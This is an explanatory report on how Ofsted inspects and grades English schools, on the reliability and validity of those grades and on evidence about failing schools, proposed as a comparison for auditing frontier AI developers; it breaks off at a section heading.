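# Ofsted-style inspection and published grades as a model for auditing frontier AI developers

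## How does an Ofsted inspection work, and why compare AI developers with schools?

Ofsted, the Office for Standards in Education, Children's Services and Skills, is the public body that inspects England's state-funded schools and publishes grades for them. Inspection exists because parents depend on schools for a decade or more but see little of what happens inside them. The headteacher knows a great deal, but has an incentive to describe the school favourably. The public is in much the same position with companies that train the most capable AI models. Anyone can use the finished product, but hardly anyone outside can watch the company test it for dangerous abilities, and most of what outsiders know about those tests comes from the company. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of independent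 verification of safety claims among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety.

People use the words "inspection", "audit" and "rating" loosely, so this section defines them. An inspection is an examination by a public body that has a legal right to enter, see records and question staff. An audit is an independent check of an organisation's claims or practices against a standard, often by a private firm that the organisation pays, as companies pay accountants to check their books. A public rating is a published grade or score that lets outsiders compare organisations. It doesn't require a visit, since a newspaper can rank schools from exam results alone.

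Ofsted inspects schools and then publishes a rating based on what it found. An inspectorate could inspect without publishing ratings, for example by reporting only to ministers in private. Evidence that a visit changed a school therefore does not show that the published grade had any effect.

### From the 1992 Act to report cards

Government inspectors had visited English schools since the nineteenth century, but Parliament created Ofsted only with the Education (Schools) Act 1992, which put every state school on a regular cycle of inspections with public reports. The first inspections under the new system took place in 1993. According to Freedman (2023), in *How could Ofsted and the Department for Education reform school inspections*, people have complained since then that the judgements are unreliable and subjective, and that inspection puts too much pressure on heads. Ofsted is a non-ministerial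 department, run by a chief inspector rather than a minister, but Freedman reports a lasting sense among school leaders that governments have used it to impose their political will.

For years, the main result of an inspection was the school's overall grade: outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. The government ended this grade for state schools in September 2024, after a coroner found that an inspection had contributed to the suicide of a headteacher, Ruth Perry. Over the next school year, inspectors still graded separate parts of a school's work on the old scale.

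The replacement is the report card, with a separate grade for each area on a new five-point scale and no overall grade. Ofsted confirmed the design in September 2025, after a 12-week consultation that drew more than 6,500 online responses, and inspectors began using it on 10 November. Almost seven in ten parents in a YouGov poll preferred the new cards to the old reports, though parents' preferences cannot show whether the grades are right.

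Ofsted's 77-page *State-funded school inspection toolkit* (2026) sets out the standards behind the grades. Anyone can download it, and Ofsted invites headteachers to use it to judge their own schools. Ofsted now revises the toolkit and its accompanying guides every year. It announced the first annual revision in June, in *Inspection materials updated ahead of September 2026*, and the changes took effect for inspections from 7 September. They are mostly clarifications. Ofsted's *Summary of changes* (2026) lists new wording on mobile phone policies and on comparing results with those of similar schools, and more guidance on how inspectors should respond to odd patterns in attendance registers.

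### Which schools, how often, and with how much warning

Ofsted inspects a school about once every four years. By law it must return within five school years of the end of the school year in which it last inspected. Under Ofsted's *Inspection information for state-funded schools* (2026), a school with a "requires improvement" grade from the old system can expect an earlier inspection, about two and a half years after its last report, and so can a good or outstanding school whose most recent visit raised doubts. Ofsted usually first inspects a new school in its third year. It can also inspect any school at any time if it has concerns, and governors can request an inspection, though Ofsted may charge them for it.

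A full inspection normally lasts two days. Inspectors arrive no earlier than 8am and, barring exceptional circumstances, leave by 5pm. English schools teach for about 190 days a year, so inspectors see two of roughly 760 teaching days in a four-year cycle.

The lead inspector usually telephones the school between 9.30 and 10 on a Monday morning, and the team arrives on Tuesday. The school must have its documents ready by 8am on Tuesday, about 22 hours after the call. After a bank holiday or a longer break, the call may come on a Tuesday instead. Ofsted can also inspect without notice, with a call about 15 minutes before the inspectors arrive. Schools may ask for a deferral but have no right to refuse an inspection. Section 10 of the Education Act 2005 gives inspectors a power of entry, and people and organisations must by law provide the information an inspection needs.

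Schools get 22 hours' notice of a routine inspection, which leaves little time to tidy up, but the timing is more predictable than that suggests. Headteachers know roughly which year the inspectors are due. The call nearly always comes early in the week, so by Monday lunchtime they can usually tell whether the rest of the week is clear.

### The team and the planning call

His Majesty's Inspectors, or HMI, are Ofsted's permanent staff. Ofsted also contracts part-time inspectors, called Ofsted Inspectors, many of whom hold jobs in schools. Since November 2025, an HMI has led every school inspection, and each team has had one more inspector than before. Team size depends on the number of pupils and the type of school.

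Before phoning the school, the lead inspector reads its last report, Ofsted's summary of its data, its website, parents' answers to an online survey, recent press coverage and any complaints. Inspectors can use complaints to decide what to look into, but Ofsted's *School inspection operating guide for inspectors* (2026) forbids using them as evidence for a grade, so inspectors must find their own evidence of any problem.

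A second call, of up to 90 minutes, follows later on the Monday. The head and colleagues describe the school, say where they think it sits on the five-point scale in each area, and agree the first day's timetable with the lead inspector. The school can choose a nominee, a senior member of staff who accompanies the lead inspector, finds documents and suggests where to look for more evidence. The nominee may be a teacher who also works for Ofsted as a contracted inspector, so some schools have a nominee with experience of inspecting.

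### What inspectors read, watch and ask

The documents due at 8am include governors' minutes, reports from any outside evaluation, attendance figures for each group of pupils, records of suspensions, bullying and physical restraint, and a list of pupils the school has taken off its roll, with reasons. Early on the first day, the lead inspector must look at the single central record, the register of background checks on staff. Ofsted asks for documents that a school already keeps and tells heads not to write anything specially for the inspection. It does not require lesson plans or predicted grades, and inspectors do not review a school's internal assessment data, though they may discuss with leaders how the school uses it.

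Inspectors do most of their observation on learning walks, where they go from lesson to lesson, usually with a school leader, and look at pupils' work and talk to pupils about it. In a secondary school, the walks begin with a group of subjects that the lead inspector picks during the planning call, after hearing the leaders' views on which are strong and which need work. In a primary school, the inspector must also listen to some of the weaker readers read aloud from an unfamiliar book.

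In case sampling, inspectors look at fewer pupils in more detail. The school lists pupils who are disadvantaged, have special educational needs or disabilities, have or have had a social worker, or face some other barrier. Inspectors choose at least about six of them. They visit those pupils in class, read their work and their files, speak to staff who know them well, and sometimes ring their parents. For example, inspectors can read the file of a child who keeps missing school to see whether staff followed the school's written absence policy.

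Inspectors hold several of these conversations without managers present. Schools must let them speak to pupils with no other adult in the room. Inspectors also meet a randomly selected group of staff, read anonymous survey answers from staff and pupils, and speak to parents at the gate if few have filled in the online survey. At an academy, they hold at least part of their meeting with the trustees without the chief executive. (An academy is a state school run by a charitable trust; a maintained school comes under the local authority.) If a school blocks all contact with pupils, inspectors are likely to grade safeguarding as "not met", which is about the worst result a school can get.

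Leaders nonetheless shape much of what inspectors see. They walk the corridors with inspectors, help plan the timetable and sit in on the team's meetings to review evidence, about five over the two days. Ofsted wants this collaboration, but on safeguarding it also tells inspectors to "probe further than simply the information a school presents". When leaders believe that evidence is not typical of the school, inspectors should try to gather more. This protects a school from being judged on an unlucky lesson, but a head has little reason to challenge a lesson that went unusually well, so the rule will tend to favour the school.

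### How evidence becomes a grade

Every school receives grades in six core areas: inclusion, curriculum and teaching, achievement, attendance and behaviour, personal development and wellbeing, and leadership and governance. Schools with early years or post-16 provision also receive a separate grade for each. The five grades, from lowest to highest, are urgent improvement, needs attention, expected standard, strong standard and exceptional.

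For each area the toolkit sets out a list of standards under each grade, and the team works up from the middle:

1. Does the school reach all the expected standards? If so, the area is at least at the expected standard.
2. Does it also reach all the strong standards? If not, the grade stays at expected standard.
3. Is there clear evidence of the further standards for exceptional practice? If so, the grade is exceptional, and otherwise strong standard.

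If the school misses any expected standard at step 1, inspectors check a list of warning signs for the bottom grade, "urgent improvement". Any one of them is likely to put the area in that grade. If none applies, the likely grade is "needs attention".

Ofsted calls this a "secure fit". An area that meets nine standards and misses one cannot reach the grade, however good the nine are, although minor inconsistencies do not count as a miss. But the standards are loosely worded, so two careful inspectors could judge the same lessons differently without either breaking a rule. For example, staff "generally" teach the curriculum well at the expected standard and do so "consistently" at the strong standard. Attendance must be "broadly" in line with national averages.

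Inspectors grade safeguarding, meaning the protection of children from harm, as "met" or "not met" rather than on the five-point scale. To pass, a school must satisfy every "met" standard and have none of the failures listed under "not met", such as not knowing where absent pupils are. A school can correct small paperwork errors during the visit. If a problem is more serious, inspectors can suspend the inspection for up to three months while the school fixes it, provided that every other area meets at least the expected standard, the leaders look capable of fixing the problem and children face no significant risk.

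### Checks, publication and complaints

Ofsted uses its own people to check inspectors' work, and grades remain provisional when the inspectors leave. During the visit, the lead inspector must call a national duty desk if an exceptional or urgent improvement grade looks likely. Senior inspectors also shadow a sample of live inspections and compare their views with the team's. Schools that may be failing get the most scrutiny. A panel of experienced inspectors, the Enhanced Consistency and Moderation Hub, reviews all the evidence in each case and can confirm the decision, recommend different grades or ask for more evidence.

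School leaders attend the grading meeting at the end of the second day, then hear the provisional grades in a feedback meeting. They may share the results with governors, colleagues and their own families, but not with parents or the public. In most cases the draft report card reaches the school within 18 working days. The school then has five working days to point out factual errors or make a formal complaint about the grades or the inspectors' conduct. Ofsted answers complaints before it finalises the card. If the school raises only small corrections, the final version normally arrives within 30 working days of the inspection. The school must pass it to parents within five working days, and Ofsted normally puts it online five working days after sending it. Parents can therefore wait up to seven weeks after the inspection, not counting school holidays, to read the report card.

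### What happens to weak schools

The law requires Ofsted to identify failing schools, which it places in one of two categories of concern. A school "requires significant improvement" if inspectors give any of the six core areas the bottom grade or find safeguarding not met. A school can go into special measures, the more serious category, only if leadership and governance gets the bottom grade, the school also fails on safeguarding or gets the bottom grade in at least one other area, and its leaders show one of five signs that they cannot turn it round, such as having no record of improvement or depending too much on outside help. The chief inspector must also agree.

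A maintained school in either category receives a compulsory order to become an academy. An academy may be moved to a new trust. A maintained school in special measures also needs the chief inspector's permission to hire newly qualified teachers.

Inspectors then return to schools with low grades. Ofsted's *School monitoring operating guide for inspectors* (2026) allows up to five visits in 18 months for a school that requires significant improvement and up to six in 24 months for one in special measures. A school whose worst grade is "needs attention" normally gets one visit within 24 months. Schools get up to five working days' notice of these visits, more than for a full inspection. Inspectors can raise a grade on a monitoring visit, though rarely above "expected standard", but can lower one only by converting the visit into a full inspection. Only a full inspection can take a school out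 of a category of concern.

### An invented report card

Suppose Ofsted inspects Fenwick Road, an imaginary maintained secondary school with 900 pupils. Its overall attendance is slightly below the national average but has risen for two years. On the first morning the inspectors pick seven pupils for case sampling. Three have special educational needs and have missed more than a tenth of their lessons. Their files show that the school sent home the same standard letter each time and did not change the help they receive. The inspectors ask for the attendance of all pupils with special needs and find that it fell from 88% to 85% in the past year, after two years of improvement. The head had noticed the fall and drawn up a plan in the summer, but it is too recent to have had any effect. The corridors are calm, and pupils say in private that teachers deal with bullying quickly.

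The toolkit has about ten expected standards for attendance and behaviour. Fenwick Road comfortably meets most of them but misses two. One requires attendance to be improving for persistently absent pupils and for the groups that leaders have focused on, and the other requires any special arrangements for pupils to be timely and well chosen. Good behaviour cannot make up for missing either one, so the school cannot get the expected standard grade.

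The team then checks the warning signs for "urgent improvement". One is attendance that is "consistently low", overall or for significant groups, with little or no sign of sustained improvement. Pupils with special needs are a significant group, but the inspectors decide that one bad year after two better ones is not consistently low, so they choose "needs attention". They must also decide whether the same finding lowers the grade for inclusion. The standard there is that support "typically" reduces barriers to learning, and it did in the lessons they visited.

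| Area | Grade | Finding that decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarding | Met | Two gaps in the record of staff checks, which the school office fixed on day 1 |
| Inclusion | Expected standard | Staff spot needs early, and support in lessons usually works |
| Curriculum and teaching | Strong standard | Teaching is consistently good across subjects and year groups |
| Achievement | Expected standard | Exam results are broadly in line with national averages, including for disadvantaged pupils |
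| Attendance and behaviour | Needs attention | Attendance of pupils with special needs is falling, and support has not changed |
| Personal development and wellbeing | Expected standard | A coherent programme reaches every year group |
| Leadership and governance | Expected standard | Leaders know the school's weaknesses and have a record of fixing them |

Fenwick Road will get an introductory call within about three months of publication and one monitoring visit within two years. If attendance for pupils with special needs had been 85% for three years, the same inspectors could reasonably have chosen urgent improvement after the same two days, depending on how they interpreted "consistently". That one grade would have put the school in a category of concern, led to up to five further visits and, once the moderators had confirmed it, triggered an academy order.

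### What would correspond in an AI company

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Most parts of an Ofsted inspection have a rough counterpart at such a company. The toolkit would correspond to a public standard for safety work. The nearest equivalent at many developers is a safety framework, a published statement of which risks the company tests for and what it will do at given danger levels. Each developer writes its own, as if each school had drafted its own toolkit. Instead of the single central record, inspectors might ask for the log of who can copy the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. They would sample cases by choosing half a dozen models or incidents and following each one through test results and internal messages to the decision to release. Engineers would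 talk to inspectors without their managers present. The safeguarding judgement might correspond to a short list of minimum requirements that no strength elsewhere could offset, and a category of concern to a power to restrict or halt a release. The lack of such a power is another of the ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in Britain.

No prominent person or organisation appears to have proposed an "Ofsted for AI". Ofsted's own AI guidance, first issued in June 2025, covers the use of AI by the schools and other providers it oversees (Ofsted, 2025). Comparing schools with AI developers is therefore an analysis of evidence, not an adopted proposal. The closest proposals draw on other models. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, uses the model of bank supervision, in which officials read internal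 documents, interview employees at every level and require changes when they see something worrying. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and rejects reliance on periodic inspection and standardised reports, on the grounds that high-stakes, fast-moving and complex industries need regulators who watch all the time. If that is right, Ofsted's model of two days of inspection in every 760 is the wrong starting point for auditing AI developers.

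Others want the state to be less directly involved. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for an industry-funded body of technical experts, overseen by the US government, to review frontier models before release, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls.

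In Britain the AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models with the developers' voluntary cooperation. It is not a regulator, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release. In October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that could change this. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms, wherever in the world the companies are.

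## How reliable and informative are inspection grades?

If ministers gain the power to inspect AI companies, someone will probably propose grading the companies too. Inspectors have graded English schools for three decades, which gives some idea of how useful such grades are. A grade helps outsiders only if another inspector would have given the same one (reliability) and if it reflects the quality people take it to measure (validity). Grades can be reliable without being valid, just as bathroom scales that always read five kilos too high are consistent but wrong.

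### Two inspectors in one school

*Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?* (Ofsted, 2017) reports a study from the 2015/16 school year in which Ofsted sent pairs of inspectors to the same schools on the same day and compared their conclusions. The visits were short inspections, one-day checks on whether a good school was still good. An inspector could conclude that it was, that there was too little evidence to say so, or that the school might now be outstanding. Either of the last two conclusions converted the visit into a full inspection.

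The lead inspector ran the visit as normal, while the second inspector followed separate lines of enquiry. Each was supposed to send a decision to Ofsted's regional office before they compared notes. These are the decisions in the 24 schools that completed the test:

| | Second inspector: more evidence needed | Second inspector: still good | Second inspector: may be outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
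| **Lead inspector: more evidence needed** | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Lead inspector: still good** | 0 | 13 | 1 |
| **Lead inspector: may be outstanding** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The pairs agreed in 22 of the 24 schools, or 92%. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance, because both inspectors chose "still good" more than half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Lead inspectors reached the three conclusions 8, 14 and 2 times, and second inspectors 9, 13 and 2 times. Two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree in (8×9 + 14×13 + 2×2) / 24² of schools, or about 45%. Kappa is therefore (0.917 − 0.448) / (1 − 0.448), or 0.85. Ofsted reports 0.795, using a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. If the only question is whether to convert the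 inspection, the pairs agreed in 23 of the 24 schools and kappa is 0.92.

The small sample matters more than the choice among these figures. With 22 agreements in 24 schools, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of agreement runs from 73% to 99%. If chance agreement stays at 45%, kappa could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. A kappa of 0.5 would put inspectors only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

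In one of the two disagreements, both inspectors heard the same leaders describe the school at the same opening meeting. The lead inspector thought the leadership so strong that the school might be outstanding, while the second inspector was not sure that the school was still good. The full inspection found that it was. In the other school, the lead inspector toured with the head and spoke to the chair of governors. The second inspector met a less senior member of staff and a different governor instead, and wondered whether the school was outstanding.

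The sample was so small because many of the planned tests did not take place. Ofsted wanted about 80 schools but arranged only 54 visits. Eight heads declined, regional offices cancelled 17 tests, often because they had no inspector to spare, and three schools turned out to be too big. Ofsted dropped two of the remaining 26, one because the inspectors had discussed the school's data beforehand and the other because a possible safeguarding problem cut the test short. In the final 24, the inspectors were not always fully independent. In one school, they had to do everything together and talked about converting the inspection before deciding to do so.

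The 92% agreement rate may also not hold for inspections in general. The schools were all primaries of above-average size that had been graded good at their previous inspection. The inspectors were all permanent HMIs who knew they were part of a study. Some cases were easy to judge. At one school, the head had already concluded that it required improvement, and neither inspector found a reason to disagree.

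Most importantly, the inspectors were not choosing a grade, so two who both wanted more evidence could count as agreeing while privately expecting different grades. Both wanted more evidence in eight schools, and the full inspections that followed found two good, three requiring improvement and three inadequate. The study also could not show how much a judgement depends on the day, because both inspectors always visited on the same day. Ofsted itself warns against applying the results to all inspections.

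Ofsted's tests of smaller tasks found less agreement. In the late 1990s it had 173 pairs of inspectors grade the same lessons. Their grades had a correlation of 0.81, but kappa was 0.53. Correlation can be higher than kappa because if one inspector always grades one step below another, their grades correlate perfectly but never match. In tests published in 2019, kappa was about 0.5 when HMIs judged the same pupils' workbooks, about 0.6 for lessons in schools and about 0.3 for lessons in colleges.

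A judgement about a whole school might be more reliable than the judgements of single lessons and workbooks behind it, because errors in those partly cancel out. The 2017 study offers some support for this. Inspectors noted their provisional views around mid-morning, and the pairs agreed in 15 of the 20 schools where both inspectors did so. Three of the other five pairs agreed by the end of the day, which Ofsted attributes to the wider evidence they had gathered by then. But two of those three pairs settled on "still good", the assumption with which every short inspection began, so this shared default may partly explain the agreement.

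### Harsh and lenient inspectors

Live inspections are a tougher test because the inspectors did not know they would be compared with their colleagues. Public records identify the lead inspector for 35,751 school inspections between September 2011 and August 2019, or 81% of all inspections in the period. These inspections had 1,376 different lead inspectors.

The largest difference was between HMIs and contracted inspectors. HMIs were harsher, putting 44% of primary schools in the bottom two grades, against 32% for contracted inspectors, and giving the lowest grade, inadequate, about twice as often (9% against 4%). Women who led primary school inspections were also slightly harsher than men, giving one of the bottom two grades to 36.4% of schools, against 33.1% for men. The lead inspector's gender made no clear difference in secondary schools, and experience made no clear difference in either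 type of school.

But Ofsted does not assign inspectors at random. It sent HMIs more often to schools with poor exam results or a previous grade of inadequate, and these schools would get lower grades from any inspector. The regression behind these figures tried to account for this by controlling for a school's previous grade, exam results, absence, region, religious character, whether it was single-sex, and the type of inspection. It also controlled for the shares of pupils who were eligible for free school meals, had special educational needs or spoke English as an additional language.

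With these controls, a primary school's odds of a lower grade were still around 50% higher under an HMI than under a contracted inspector. If contracted inspectors put 32% of a group of primary schools in the bottom two grades, HMIs visiting the same group would put about 41% there. The gap for secondary schools was smaller and varied more, with odds 13% to 32% higher depending on which controls the model included.

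Ofsted also has information about schools that appears in no public dataset, such as a parent's complaint that a school ignores bullying or the resignation of three senior teachers in one term. If Ofsted tends to send HMIs to schools with such problems, they will look harsher simply because those schools are worse. Controlling for known differences between schools narrowed the gap only slightly, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The gender gap is harder to explain this way. Women and men led inspections of very similar primary schools, so Ofsted would have to be sending women to the worse ones for reasons unrelated to exam results, absence, intake or past grades.

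When these differences are combined, the model predicts that a female HMI leading an inspection with a colleague would find 9.0% of primary schools inadequate, while a male contracted inspector working alone would find 4.5% of comparable schools inadequate. For outstanding, the figures are almost exactly reversed. Some of this gap comes from team size, where unrecorded differences between schools are a particular worry, because Ofsted might well send a second inspector to a school it expects to be difficult.

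Differences between lead inspectors account for about 9.5% of the variation in primary grades and 5% to 7% in secondary grades, so most of the variation has other causes. These percentages reflect only consistent harshness or leniency. An inspector who is severe one day and generous the next adds just as much unreliability, but the percentages don't include it because it averages out over the inspector's career.

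These findings are consistent with the 2017 study, which paired HMIs with HMIs and so could not have detected the largest gap, between HMIs and contracted inspectors. They also don't show which group was right. Contracted inspectors may be lenient with heads because many are heads who face inspection themselves, or they may understand better what a school can achieve with its pupils. Separately, some schools employ an inspector for their own advantage. Now that HMIs lead every inspection, the gap between the two kinds of lead inspector has gone, but the differences among HMIs remain. Ofsted's moderators re-examine the lowest grades, but mainly using the evidence the inspection team chose to collect.

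### What the grade tells a parent

Inspection grades appear to track results closely. Ofsted's *The ‘achievement’ grade, attainment data and schools in challenging circumstances* (2026) compares the new achievement grades with disadvantaged pupils' scores on Attainment 8, which adds up a pupil's exam results across eight subjects. Nationally, these pupils average 34.9. They averaged 30.4 in secondary schools graded "needs attention" for achievement, 35.9 in those at the expected standard and 47.2 in those at the strong standard. Results also rise with the achievement grade in primary schools.

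The match between grades and exam results is weak evidence that the grades are valid, because inspectors read a summary of the school's exam data before they arrive. Copying the grade straight from that summary would produce an even closer match. A better test is whether grades predict something the inspectors hadn't seen. The economist Iftikhar Hussain found that they predict what pupils and parents report about a school.

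Parents choosing a secondary school want to know what it will be like while their child is there. The grades published when they choose are a weak guide to how schools later turn out for the children who enrol, partly because the judgements are old and headteachers move on.

Even a perfectly accurate inspection could be of little use to parents choosing a secondary school, because the school has changed by the time their child takes GCSE exams. Families apply in the autumn of the child's last year at primary school, about five and a half years before those exams. If Ofsted inspects a school every four years, the grade is on average two years old when the family reads it, so the typical inspection takes place seven or eight years before the exams that parents care about. If one head in ten left each year, fewer than half of schools would still have the same head at the end of that period.

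Report cards contain more detail than the old overall grade, but they go out of date just as fast. Monitoring visits can update a weak school's card, while a strong school's card may go unchanged for four years, so parents have the oldest information about the schools with the best grades.

### Disadvantage and region in the first report cards

The first year of report cards raises a different worry about validity. More than 3,000 inspections took place in the 2025/26 school year, and *What can we learn from the first year of Ofsted report cards?* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) reports that schools with more disadvantaged pupils were more likely to get low grades for achievement and for attendance and behaviour. For achievement, 44% of schools with above-average eligibility for free school meals missed the expected standard, compared with 15% of schools with below-average disadvantage (Greensheets,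 *‘Enough is enough’ says Oliver, as Ofsted annual report published*, 2026).

These schools are not a representative sample of England's schools. Inspectors had reached only 15% of state schools, and they visited those with poor previous grades or other concerns sooner. The first 125 schools, inspected in November 2025, had volunteered. This selection makes the overall share of low grades hard to interpret, but the gap looks stable. Among the 921 schools whose report cards were out by the end of April, the corresponding figures were 43% and 16%.

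Schools in poor areas may get lower grades because they are worse, for instance because they struggle to recruit teachers, or because the grade partly measures which children attend. Inspectors are supposed to allow for intake by comparing a school's disadvantaged pupils with disadvantaged pupils nationally. They also do not mark poor schools down across the board. Ofsted found that, of 126 schools with above-average disadvantage whose achievement grade fell below the expected standard, 54% still met the standard for leadership and governance. Overall, 20% of high-disadvantage schools missed the leadership standard, compared with 8% of low-disadvantage schools, a much smaller gap than for achievement.

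Ofsted's explanation is that good leaders improve behaviour quickly, teaching more slowly and exam results last. If so, schools with strong leadership and weak achievement should improve their results within a few years, and later report cards will show whether they do. If achievement at these schools stays weak, intake will look like the better explanation.

The inclusion grade is harder to defend on these grounds. It should credit schools for how well they support pupils who face barriers. Yet schools with many pupils who have special educational needs are five times more likely to miss the standard, according to Tes' *High SEND schools 5 times more likely to miss Ofsted inclusion standard* (2026). Inspectors could be judging these schools accurately, since supporting sixty such pupils well is harder than supporting six. But the disparity still gives headteachers a reason to prefer that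 children with complex needs apply to other schools.

Disadvantage cannot fully explain regional differences in grades. Ofsted (2026), summarising its annual report on 3 December, reports that London and the North West have about the same number of pupils and similar shares eligible for free school meals. Yet 41% of secondary schools in the North West fell below the expected standard for achievement, more than three times the London rate. In London, 61% of schools got one of the top two grades for inclusion, against 32% elsewhere. Greensheets gives the corresponding figures for leadership and governance as 51% and 20%.

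Either London's schools are much better or its inspectors are more generous. Ofsted organises inspectors in regional teams, so local grading habits could develop. Exam results provide an outside check on achievement grades, since Ofsted doesn't mark the exams. No comparable check exists for inclusion and leadership, where London's lead at the top of the scale is striking. Ofsted could test whether its regional teams grade differently by having teams from different regions independently grade the same schools.

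In September 2026 Ofsted began giving inspectors comparisons with similar schools, too late to affect the first year's grades. It is also looking for ways to reduce the disparities, as Chantler-Hicks (2026) reports in *What you need to know from Ofsted's annual report*. The education secretary is drawing up further changes to the framework. But adjusting for intake would make a grade a better measure of what the school contributes and a worse measure of how well its pupils are doing. Parents may want either measure, and a single achievement grade cannot provide both.

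### Six grades or one impression?

The report card was supposed to show a school's strengths and weaknesses separately. Tes' *Revealed* (2026) found that only 5% of schools received grades showing both. Ofsted's *Main findings* (2026), which covers the first 921 report cards, reports that 73% of schools received a mix of grades. Both figures can be correct if a strength is a grade above the expected standard and a weakness is one below it. Most mixed cards would then combine "expected standard" with either higher or lower grades, but not both.

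The six core grades are clearly correlated. If they were independent, and each grade was as common as it was in those 921 schools, about 57% of schools would have at least one grade above the expected standard and at least one below, compared with the actual 5%. Only about 3% would have the expected standard in all six areas, whereas 16% did.

One possibility is that the qualities themselves go together. A capable head hires good teachers, and good teachers get good results. The other is that inspectors form one impression of a school and let it colour every grade, which psychologists call a halo effect. A simple halo should affect all pairs of areas about equally. Ofsted's statistics show how often each pair received the same grade, and kappa can again remove the matches that chance would produce:

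| Pair of areas | Same grade | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum and teaching / achievement | 80% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Curriculum and teaching / leadership and governance | 80% | 43% | 0.65 |
| Inclusion / leadership and governance | 73% | 41% | 0.54 |
| Attendance and behaviour / personal development and wellbeing | 64% | 41% | 0.39 |
| Attendance and behaviour / achievement | 54% | 37% | 0.28 |
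| Personal development and wellbeing / achievement | 47% | 36% | 0.17 |

The links between grades and exam results differ a great deal, and their order makes sense, since teaching should have more to do with them than a school's personal development programme does. This is good evidence against the idea that one impression determines all of a school's grades.

A narrower halo effect could still produce the pattern in the table. Inspectors see exam results before they see any lessons. If poor results lead them to expect poor teaching, they may notice the dull lessons and forget the lively ones, then blame the school's leaders for both the results and the teaching. Grades for achievement, teaching and leadership would then rise and fall together, while the grade for personal development would be largely unaffected. The same pattern would appear if leadership, teaching and achievement really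 did affect one another, and the grades alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. Ofsted could test for a halo effect by having one inspector grade teaching without seeing the exam data while a colleague grades it in the usual way. If the first inspector's teaching grades were much less closely linked to achievement, the halo effect would be real.

The number of grades also creates a reliability problem that the old overall grade did not have. There appears to be no published test in which two teams independently complete a report card for the same school. If a second team matched each grade 90% of the time, and disagreements were independent, it would reproduce all six core grades in only 53% of schools. At 75% per grade, it would do so in 18%. Disagreements in related areas probably occur together, which would raise both figures somewhat. Even so, when a card shows five areas at the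 expected standard and one a step higher, parents should give the difference little weight.

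## Does being inspected and graded improve schools, and at what cost?

Grades could be worth publishing even if parents can learn little from them, as long as a bad grade pushes a school to improve. Schools that fail an inspection tend to get better results afterwards, but some would have improved without an inspection.

### Why failed schools partly recover anyway

A school's test results depend partly on lasting factors, such as the quality of its teachers, and partly on luck, because some year groups are stronger than others. In a primary school with one class per year group, about 30 pupils take the national tests at age 11. Even if nothing about the school changes, their average score will typically differ from the school's long-run average by about 0.18 standard deviations of individual pupils' scores (1/√30).

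A bad year also makes inspectors more likely to fail a school. Between 2006 and 2009, about 6% of schools failed. *The School Inspector Calls* (Hussain, 2013) reports that a drop of 10 percentile points in a school's national test ranking was associated with a rise of 3 percentage points in its chance of failing. Failed schools therefore include many that were just unlucky, and these schools' results will tend to improve the next year even if nobody there does anything differently, an effect called regression to the mean. If 70% of the variation in schools' results lasts from year to year and 30% is luck, for example, a school that is 10 points below average this year can expect to be 7 points below next year (0.7 × 10). Simply comparing a failed school's results before and after the inspection would wrongly credit Ofsted with that 3-point improvement.

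FFT Education Datalab, which analyses English school data, found that many secondary schools improved a great deal soon after Ofsted had judged them more harshly than their exam data suggested. This happened even when pupils sat their exams within months of the visit, which the researchers thought was too soon for the inspection to have had much influence.

### Schools that failed before and after the May tests

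Hussain used the school calendar to separate the effect of failing from the natural rebound. His study, published in final form as Hussain (2015), in *Subjective Performance Evaluation in the Public Sector*, covers primary schools that failed between 2005/06 and 2008/09. Pupils took the age-11 tests over five days in the second week of May, and the results came out in mid-July. Hussain compared two groups of schools that failed in the same academic year:

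- Inspectors failed the early group between September and November, so these schools had up to eight months to respond before their pupils took the tests.
- Inspectors failed the late group between mid-May and mid-July, when the pupils had already taken the tests but nobody yet knew the results.

Inspectors had the same information about both groups (test results from earlier years), so each group should contain a similar mix of weak schools and unlucky ones. Hussain (2011) explains in *School inspections* that if results would have recovered anyway, they should have done so in the late group too. Any extra gain in the early group is then the effect of failing the inspection. The groups were also similar in their previous year's results, their last inspection grade, and the shares of pupils who were white British or received free school meals.

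Pupils in the early group scored 0.12 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.07 to 0.09 higher in English. A gain of 0.12 would move a pupil from the middle of the national distribution to about the 55th percentile. Hussain equates the gains to between a third and half of a year's normal teaching, which is a lot for at most eight months' work. The weakest pupils gained most:

| Pupils' attainment at age 7 | Gain in maths (standard deviations) | Gain in English (standard deviations) |
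|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Middle half | 0.10 to 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.10 |
| Highest quarter | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Hussain suggests that teachers had been making less effort with weak pupils, whose parents are poorer on average and perhaps less likely to complain, and that failing an inspection ended this. His explanation fits the figures, but he had no direct measure of teachers' effort.

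Schools that inspectors rated highly showed no change in test scores after their inspections, so a visit and some feedback seem to do little by themselves, at least in the short term. A failing school received feedback along with a public grade, more inspections and the threat of a worse category, and the worst schools could also get new leaders and extra resources. Hussain's experiment measures the effect of all this together, so it can't show whether a private warning would have worked as well.

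The results cover only primary schools that failed inspection, in a period that ended in 2009. Hussain compared schools that failed early with schools that failed late, so his figures do not show what would happen if Ofsted failed more schools.

### Real learning or better test-taking?

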